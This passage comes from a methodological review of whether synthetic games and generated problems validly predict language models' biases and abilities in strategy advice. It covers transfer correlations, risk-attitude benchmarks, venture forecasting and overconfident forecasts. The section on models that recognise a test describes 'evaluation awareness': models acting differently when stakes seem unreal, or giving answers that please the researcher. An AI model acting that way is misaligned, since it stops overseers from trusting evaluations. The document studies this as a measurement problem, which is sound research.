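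In *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science*, Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin (2026) simulated communities of 100 researchers, each making 20 yes-or-no decisions. The value of each decision depended on nine others. An AI tool covered ten of the decisions and recommended whatever the most successful researcher was doing on them. When at least 80% of the dependencies were between decisions in the same group of ten, either covered or uncovered, low to moderate use of the tool improved the average result. At 70% or less, the tool brought almost no benefit, and heavy use did harm. The number of dependencies was the same in both cases, so the conclusion depended on how they were arranged.

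That result counts against drawing conclusions from one standard kind of landscape, but it also supports using NK models, because the framework made it possible to discover the result. Fazelpour and colleagues defend the abstraction by arguing that a study of one AI tool may apply only to that tool, while an abstract model can identify the conditions under which a whole class of tools helps.

They also acknowledge its limits. Their simulated researchers learn the true score of any change immediately, so bad advice sets them back only one round. In real science, the damage may appear much later. Payoffs in the simulation stay fixed and don't depend on what others discover, and the researchers have no beliefs that could be wrong. The last limit wouldn't apply to a language model on the same landscape, because the model has many beliefs.

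Immediate feedback is the most serious limit for research on priors. A prior that counts for as much as ten observations, like the Beta(3,7) prior from the switching-point example, has 91% of the weight in the player's estimate after one result but only 10% after 90. A company that chooses a strategy may get one ambiguous result in several years. A long game with quick feedback therefore makes a prior look much less important than it would be in strategy, and good performance in one is weak evidence that the prior is harmless.

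Experimenters can remove several of these limits. They can delay the feedback, add noise, let the payoffs drift, allow only three or four trials, or build the interactions in layers. They can also write invented causal rules into the prompt, such as one machine needing another's output. This would test whether a model reasons well from causes, but not what it believes about causes in business.

### Landscapes measured in real systems

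Some systems offer a middle ground between random numbers and real companies because scientists can measure them almost completely. A protein, for example, is a chain of amino acids, and varying only a few positions gives few enough variants for laboratories to test in bulk. The tests produce a landscape with known scores whose interactions come from chemistry rather than a random procedure. Vuculescu and colleagues call for more comparisons of this sort between NK landscapes and the features of real problems.

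Such landscapes are a useful check on simulated ones. Karim and Keon's lists of untried candidates also helped on a protein landscape, so the lists' effect can't be just a peculiarity of random interactions.

Measured landscapes also have disadvantages. The scores include laboratory error, so the ground truth is only approximate. A published dataset may be in a model's training text. Each protein provides only one landscape, so a researcher can't produce a thousand new ones by changing a seed. As a compromise, a researcher could come close to representative design by measuring properties of real landscapes, such as how similar neighbours' scores are, how many changes have no effect and how many destroy the protein, and then setting a generator to match.

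Strategy has no such dataset. A company can try only one combination of choices at a time, in a market that keeps changing. Representative design requires facts about the target, and those facts are missing for the decisions where people most want these tests.

The best available substitute is to vary the generator over every plausible structure and see which conclusions still hold. If a model's leaning lowers its reward whether interactions are few or many and whether feedback is fast or slow, it is probably a real weakness. If the leaning helps in half of the generators and hurts in the rest, it is a bias only if real businesses are more like the half where it hurts, and the test can't determine that.

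### Models that recognise a test

The developmental psychologist Urie Bronfenbrenner used another definition of ecological validity. According to Holleman and colleagues, he asked whether the environment that subjects experience has the properties the investigator assumes. By this definition, an unfamiliar laboratory room is valid for studying how children react to unfamiliar places. Similarly, a test of a language model is valid if the model treats the problem as the experimenter intends, but it may not be if the model treats the problem as an exam.

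People behave differently when they feel observed. In an experiment Levitt and List describe, 46% of participants gave away at least $3 of $10 under normal conditions, compared with 16% when the experimenter couldn't link choices to individuals. They note that other studies cast doubt on the size of this effect. Alexander and Kling identify the equivalent for language models as *evaluation awareness*, behaving differently depending on whether the stakes seem real. They cite 2025 work on it by Needham and colleagues but didn't test for it in their own survey. The questionnaire results do show that an earlier part of a test can change what a model does in a later part.

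Synthetic problems must be among the easiest tests for a model to recognise, since few users ask for help with an unnamed function or a machine that detects blickets. Recognising the test should matter least when the task is to maximise a clear payoff, because the best move is the same in a test as in real use. A model might still try harder in one than in the other.

A test of leanings can mislead if the model gives the answer that seems most likely to please the researcher. Abstract problems reduce this risk. In a case about whether to automate jobs or help workers do them better, it is easy to guess which recommendation sounds more responsible, whereas no choice on an unlabelled landscape sounds better than any other. So although a realistic test may be harder to recognise as a test, it may also be easier to answer in a pleasing way.

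Experimenters could measure the effect by presenting the same decision, with identical payoffs and evidence, in three settings: an announced experiment, a problem given without comment, and an ordinary piece of work with files to read and a result to deliver. It would also help to give the choice consequences within the test, as in *AI Revealed Preferences*, so that a model that picks the longer plan has to carry it out. If a model is more patient in the announced experiment than in the ordinary work, the extra patience is a response to the test and shouldn't count as part of its prior about when waiting is worthwhile.

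## Whether results carry over to other tasks and to real decisions

A synthetic test might predict which models will do best on other tasks, or what errors a model will make on them. Nearly all the evidence on transfer concerns rankings of ability. It reveals little about biases, because rankings don't reflect biases that all the models share.

Suppose that in generated worlds three models choose the later reward 10, 20 and 30 percentage points more often than they should. On a company's real decisions, the same models might choose it 30, 20 and 10 points less often than they should. The order from least to most patient is the same in both settings, so the rank correlation is a perfect 1. Yet anyone who used the test to correct the models for excess patience would make their advice worse. If $b$ is a model's bias, the relationship between the two settings is roughly

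$$b_{\text{real}} = \alpha + \beta\, b_{\text{test}} + \text{noise}$$

In the example, $\beta$ is 1 and $\alpha$ is −40. A high correlation shows that $\beta$ is positive and the noise is small. Correcting a bias also requires knowing $\alpha$, which a correlation doesn't measure.

### Rankings of ability

The most thorough tests of rankings come from GENSTRAT, the generator of betting games. Shadarevian and colleagues used their 50 benchmark games to predict how strong each model would be on ten new ones, and fixed the predictions before any match. They then turned to less similar games, which were generated card games with no betting and six new games built without the betting generator. Ten models played each set.

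| Games | Rank correlation with the benchmark |
|---|---|
| Ten fresh betting games | 0.96 |
| Ten card games without betting | 0.83 |
| Secret objectives and accusations | 0.88 |
| Drafting cards from a market | 0.66 |
| Bluffing about when to end the game | 0.84 |
| Board game with hidden areas | 0.79 |
| Repeated competition in a market | 0.78 |
| Negotiating a contract | 0.82 |
| Average strength over the last six | 0.95 |

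Each of the last six games had only 30 to 36 paired matches, so some of the disagreement on single games is noise, and averaging removes much of it.

A ranking that holds across games might simply reflect general capability. To check this, Shadarevian and colleagues controlled for scores on LMArena, a leaderboard based on people's votes between chatbot answers. The benchmark and the six new games still had a rank correlation of 0.90, though with a very wide interval, from 0.34 to 1.00. This check was a follow-up to their planned test, which used only three of the games and gave 0.98.

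Some of the agreement is easy to achieve because the models differ widely in strength, from GPT-6 Astra to Llama 3.3 70B. Shadarevian and colleagues don't split the 0.95 by strength, but their published scores give 0.70 among the five frontier models and 0.90 among the other five. With five models, about 12% of random orderings would reach 0.70. So the evidence that the benchmark can rank the strongest models, the ones people would want to choose between, is much weaker than the overall figure suggests. Claude Fable 5.1, for instance, won the board game and came third in the market, but finished in the bottom half in all three new card games.

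All of these games also run on one engine. Every model reads a rulebook and picks from a menu of legal moves, so a model that handles long instructions badly will do badly throughout. This may partly explain why Llama lost ground as games grew larger, since accounting for the length of the rulebook cut that loss from 0.51 to 0.20 chips per game for each standard deviation of size. In the negotiation, stronger models claimed more of each deal for themselves, but the ranking was less closely related to how much value the two sides created together, with a correlation of 0.54. A company that wants agreements both sides will keep would therefore learn less from the betting games than the 0.82 suggests.

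Chen and colleagues provide a harder test, because their black-box optimization benchmark draws its tasks from different fields. They ran seven models with the same agent software on one task from each of five areas. They don't report correlations between the tasks, so the bottom row is a new calculation from their scores.

| Model | Synthetic function | Database settings | Model tuning | Chip layout | Molecule design |
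|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.664 | 0.501 | 0.617 | 0.534 | 0.642 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.608 | 0.364 | 0.616 | 0.125 | 0.821 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.552 | 0.299 | 0.572 | 0.673 | 0.823 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.505 | 0.193 | 0.600 | 0.443 | 0.820 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.411 | 0.134 | 0.526 | 0.275 | 0.823 |
| Kimi-K3 | 0.329 | 0.032 | 0.596 | 0.239 | 0.814 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.159 | 0.039 | 0.509 | 0.315 | 0.817 |
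| Rank correlation with the synthetic function | | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.29 | 0.00 |

The models rank in almost exactly the same order on the synthetic function as on the database task, even though the function has no meaningful names, which is encouraging for abstract tests. The agreement is weaker for candidates with more structure, such as chip layouts and molecules. These can be invalid, whereas the function accepts any point in its range.

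The low figures are weak evidence, though. Six of the seven molecule scores lie between 0.814 and 0.823, so the models' order on that task means little. The low correlation for chips depends heavily on Gemini 3.1 Pro, which came second on the function and last on the layout. Without it, the correlation rises from 0.29 to 0.77. With seven models and one task per area, a correlation of 0.29 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.9.

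### From unknown functions to working code

Redko and colleagues tested whether a diagnosis of how models behave, rather than a ranking of models, carries over to another task. In their tests on unknown functions, models had stayed close to the best point found so far and fallen back on textbook methods. The researchers then had models write kernels, small programs that perform operations such as matrix multiplication on a graphics chip. Kernels have practical uses, and an experimenter can still check whether one is correct and measure its speed.

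The first comparison pitted CUDA, a common language for this work, against TVM IR, which is much rarer in public code. Three models revised their kernels over up to five rounds of feedback. The share of correct kernels generally rose over the rounds in CUDA and fell in TVM IR. On the harder kernels with small inputs, for example, gpt-oss-120b went from 33% to 44% correct in CUDA and from 65% to 35% in TVM IR. Redko and colleagues think feedback helps only where a model already knows the language well.

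A difference between the tasks may be a simpler explanation for some of the gap. The models had to translate a program from another language into CUDA, but in TVM IR they received a correct program and had to make it faster, so each revision could break it. Redko and colleagues acknowledge this and say they can't attribute the result to familiarity alone.

Changing the input size is a cleaner comparison because the language stays the same. At the usual sizes, the models' TVM IR kernels were roughly as fast as those from MetaSchedule, a conventional search program. When Redko and colleagues made the inputs much smaller, in one case cutting matrices from thousands of rows to 128, MetaSchedule produced the faster kernel 65–71% of the time, depending on the model.

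A further experiment, in which two models wrote CUDA kernels for ten input sizes, suggests why. The prompt stated the size, but the models used much the same settings for every size. For matrix multiplication, three values covered up to 78% of the kernels. Explicitly telling the models to pay attention to the size had no measurable effect. Their standard settings made some kernels up to 1.76 times slower than necessary. The models may have been repeating a habit, or they may not have known which settings suit small inputs. Giving them a table of measured running times would distinguish between these explanations.

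Finally, Redko and colleagues fixed the code and let the models tune only the settings. The models tried a much narrower range of values than TPE, a standard optimizer, and TPE found faster kernels. This result comes closest to showing that a bias measured in an artificial problem also appears in practical work, though the match is only in direction. The experiments included too few models to show whether the one that searched most narrowly on functions also did so on kernels. The finding may apply only to models that propose each point directly, since DeepSeek V4.1 Flash beat the conventional optimizers on unknown functions once it could write its own code.

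### Attitudes to risk in bets and in stories

Risk aversion is another candidate, because it is easy to measure with an abstract bet, and the bet is easy to rewrite as a realistic choice. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) uses both forms. In the abstract version, a model chooses between a 50% chance of 20 tokens and a certain payment of 5 to 15 tokens. The *certainty equivalent* is the certain payment at which the model is indifferent between the two options. It should be about 10 tokens for a model that maximizes the average payoff, and lower for a cautious one. The realistic versions put the same choice in an everyday situation, and other versions change who benefits and what the payoff is.

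Newer models were mostly close to neutral and more consistent across the versions. Mikaelson and colleagues attribute this to the models' greater use of expected-value calculations. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, mostly treated scenarios as arithmetic and gave surprisingly little weight to legal or moral details. Claude Opus 5 was more cautious, and its choices varied more with the subject of the scenario. So for a model like GPT-5.6 Sol, choices on abstract bets apparently predict choices in described situations.

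Every experiment states the odds, which are always even. A company deciding whether to enter a market isn't given the odds, so a model advising it has to estimate them from its own expectations. Two models could both be risk-neutral when the odds are stated and still give opposite advice because they estimate the odds differently. Consistent answers in these experiments are therefore evidence about a model's attitude to risk, not about its beliefs. Mikaelson and colleagues also warn that answers about lotteries may not predict what a model does when it acts as an agent.

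An estimate of a bias can also go out of date quickly. The certainty equivalent was 7.57 tokens for GPT-4.1, 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6. Mikaelson and colleagues count 9.49 as risk-neutral, presumably because the payments rise in whole tokens. Correcting a new model for its predecessor's caution would push it towards taking too much risk.

Sun and colleagues found that the order of models by boldness was stable across drone, medical and investment tasks, except that Grok 4 shifted. Part of that shift may be noise, because at the same perceived risk Grok 4 made its most common choice about patients only 66% of the time, compared with at least 91% for the other models. All three tasks were simulations, so they are not evidence about real flights, patients or investments.

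Asking models about their attitude to risk is unlikely to replace testing their behavior. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) describes risk-taking as the trait for which researchers have most consistently failed to connect models' self-reports to their behavior.

No study appears to have estimated the same bias first in generated problems with known payoffs and then in real decisions with known outcomes. Both $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are therefore unknown for the leanings in strategy advice.

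### Predicting which ventures will raise money

Some researchers have tested models on business questions that were open at the time and have since been settled. In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) asked models to forecast the results of 30 American technology projects that were raising money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter in the autumn of 2025. Every project launched after the models' training data ended, and the researchers deposited the forecasts in a public archive before the results were known, so nobody could have recalled or looked up the answers.

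Each forecaster worked from summaries of about 500 words that left out the project's name and the money raised so far. The models compared every pair of projects in both orders, for a total of 870 comparisons, and each time chose the project they expected to raise more money. A group of 346 people with management experience split the same comparisons among themselves. Three investors with business-school training each ranked all 30 projects on camera, without using any technology.

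| Forecaster | Rank correlation with money raised | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.74 | 79% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.71 | 78% |
| Best investor | 0.45 | 67% |
| Managers combined | 0.19 | 56% |
| Weakest investor | 0.04 | 52% |

The best models clearly beat the managers, but their lead over the best investor is less certain (p = 0.063 for Gemini 2.5 Pro), and three investors are too few to represent the profession. The managers did much better on another measure: their five favourite projects raised 85% as much as the five most successful ones, compared with 50% for the best investor's favourites. The managers evidently spotted the big successes and made their mistakes among the mediocre projects, where a mistake costs an investor little.

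In a second round with 26 other projects, the models were slightly less accurate. Their rankings in the two rounds correlated at about 0.54, so a model's rank is only partly stable.

The tournament is good evidence that models can make some predictions about business rather than only repeat past opinion, because the projects were new and the models forecast real outcomes. But it tests a narrow part of strategic judgement. The models compared plans that other people had written, and their forecasts had no effect on the results. A strategist also has to come up with the plan and expect competitors to respond.

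Money raised on Kickstarter measures how attractive the public finds a project, not whether the company later makes a profit. A model that absorbed popular enthusiasms from its training text should predict the amount raised well. A preference for fashionable ideas that looks like a bias in strategy advice could therefore be an accurate prior on a crowdfunding site. Rankings also hide any error that affects all projects equally, so a model that predicted ten times the actual amount for every project would still get a perfect score.

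Csaszar and colleagues checked which benchmarks predicted success in the tournament. Among 19 models, scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, accounted for 32% of the variation in accuracy. A programming benchmark accounted for 9% and a test of broad academic knowledge for 4%. None of the three uses generated problems with known payoffs. Gemini 2.5 Pro is the only model tested in both this tournament and GENSTRAT, so nobody can yet calculate whether skill at the generated games predicts foresight about ventures. Running the tournament's models on generated games would be an inexpensive way to test this.

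Most strategy simulations can't provide such a check. In *Can LLMs Be CEOs?* (Dai, Peng and colleagues, 2026), for instance, models move money between the divisions of an imaginary company and are scored on how well their plans fit profiles that the researchers consider acceptable. A high score shows that a model agrees with the researchers, who may be wrong about what works.

### Questions that nobody can answer

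The simplest generated problem is a fair coin toss. A similar real problem is predicting whether a share price will be higher in ten trading days, which is close to a coin toss for anyone without inside information. Aggarwal (2026), in *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act*, asked 12 frontier models such questions. A model could give a client a probability, search the web, or decline because the outcome was unpredictable. The test set contained equal numbers of rises and falls.

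The models gave a forecast 6.5% of the time when the prompt contained only the question, and 54.0% of the time when it also contained a professional-looking panel of market indicators. In a separate experiment, they gave forecasts about as often when every figure in the panel was invented (36.8%) as when the figures were real (37.6%). With a shorter panel, they gave forecasts 24.5% of the time.

The same models handled an explicitly labelled fair coin almost perfectly, but this result clearly did not carry over to a market question with much the same uncertainty. An experimenter who tested them only on coins would have concluded that they recognise pure chance, and so would have wrongly predicted how they act on the market question. The cause seems to be the context of the question rather than the underlying problem.

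The failure also looks more like a habit than a false belief. When Aggarwal told the models to decide first whether the question was answerable, they classified it as unpredictable 90% of the time and then gave a forecast in only 0.4% of those cases. In the main experiment, the full panel moved their stated probabilities from an average of 4.7 points away from 50% to an average of only 7.7 points away.

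Those small movements also make the headline figure less alarming. Aggarwal counts any forecast as a commitment, even one of 52%, which tells the client almost the truth. Counting only forecasts at least 15 points from 50% reduces the commitment rate with a full panel from 54.0% to 7.5%. The forecasts were still slightly worse than answering 50% every time, with an average squared error of 0.281 compared with 0.250.

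For individual models, a bias measured on one set of questions may not carry over to another. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave forecasts on 45.8% of one set of market questions but on none of the questions in a second set about cryptocurrencies, sports and weather. Claude Opus 4.8 gave forecasts on 12.5% of the first set and 86.1% of the second. Both sets were meant to measure the same tendency, but Opus looked more cautious on the first and Haiku on the second. The second set used different panels as well as different subjects, so the cause of the reversal is unclear.

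A generator could pair a random outcome with an impressive but irrelevant report in half of the cases, and with a report that settles the question in the other half. A model that declined every question would then fail as clearly as one that answered them all.

### What training gains can show

Aggarwal used almost exactly this design for training. The 540 training cases were mostly about dice, coins, jars and timers, and some included useless panels. After training on them, a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, gave no forecasts on the original 40 market questions but still answered questions that the panel could settle. The model may have used a shortcut, because the unpredictable questions in the later test sets all contained the word "will" and the answerable ones did not, but the training also worked on a set without this pattern.

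The behavior also depended on the answer format. The model declined correctly when the required format left room for reasoning first, but often failed to when the format required an immediate answer. In one run of a variant of the training, it gave a forecast for all 48 unpredictable questions when it had to answer immediately.

Other training results also suggest that gains carry over to new tasks. Qiu and colleagues trained models to imitate a Bayesian assistant on the flight-recommendation task that *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* later analysed. According to *Adaptive Domain Models* (2026), this improved how the models updated their beliefs in both recommendation and shopping tasks. Small models trained in fictional worlds of families and friends also got better at finding facts about the real world.

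These gains show that a model can learn a useful skill from an artificial problem, but they are limited evidence for synthetic tests because they don't show that a model's score on that problem before such training predicts anything. Suppose model A scores 60 on generated games and 50 on real tasks, while model B scores 40 and 70. Training on the games raises all four scores by 10, so the gain carries over fully to the real tasks. Choosing the model with the higher game score would still mean choosing A, which is worse at the real tasks.

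Conversely, a game might rank models accurately because it measures general reasoning, even if training on it doesn't help with other tasks. To validate a test, an experimenter therefore needs scores from many models before any of them train on it, along with the same models' results on the real task.

Csaszar and colleagues suggest that models could practise strategy in simulated markets, as robots learn in simulators before they move to the physical world. Roboticists can discover a simulator's errors by running the physical robot, often within minutes, but a company might need years to discover that a simulated market rewarded the wrong strategy. By then, the market and the model would both have changed.
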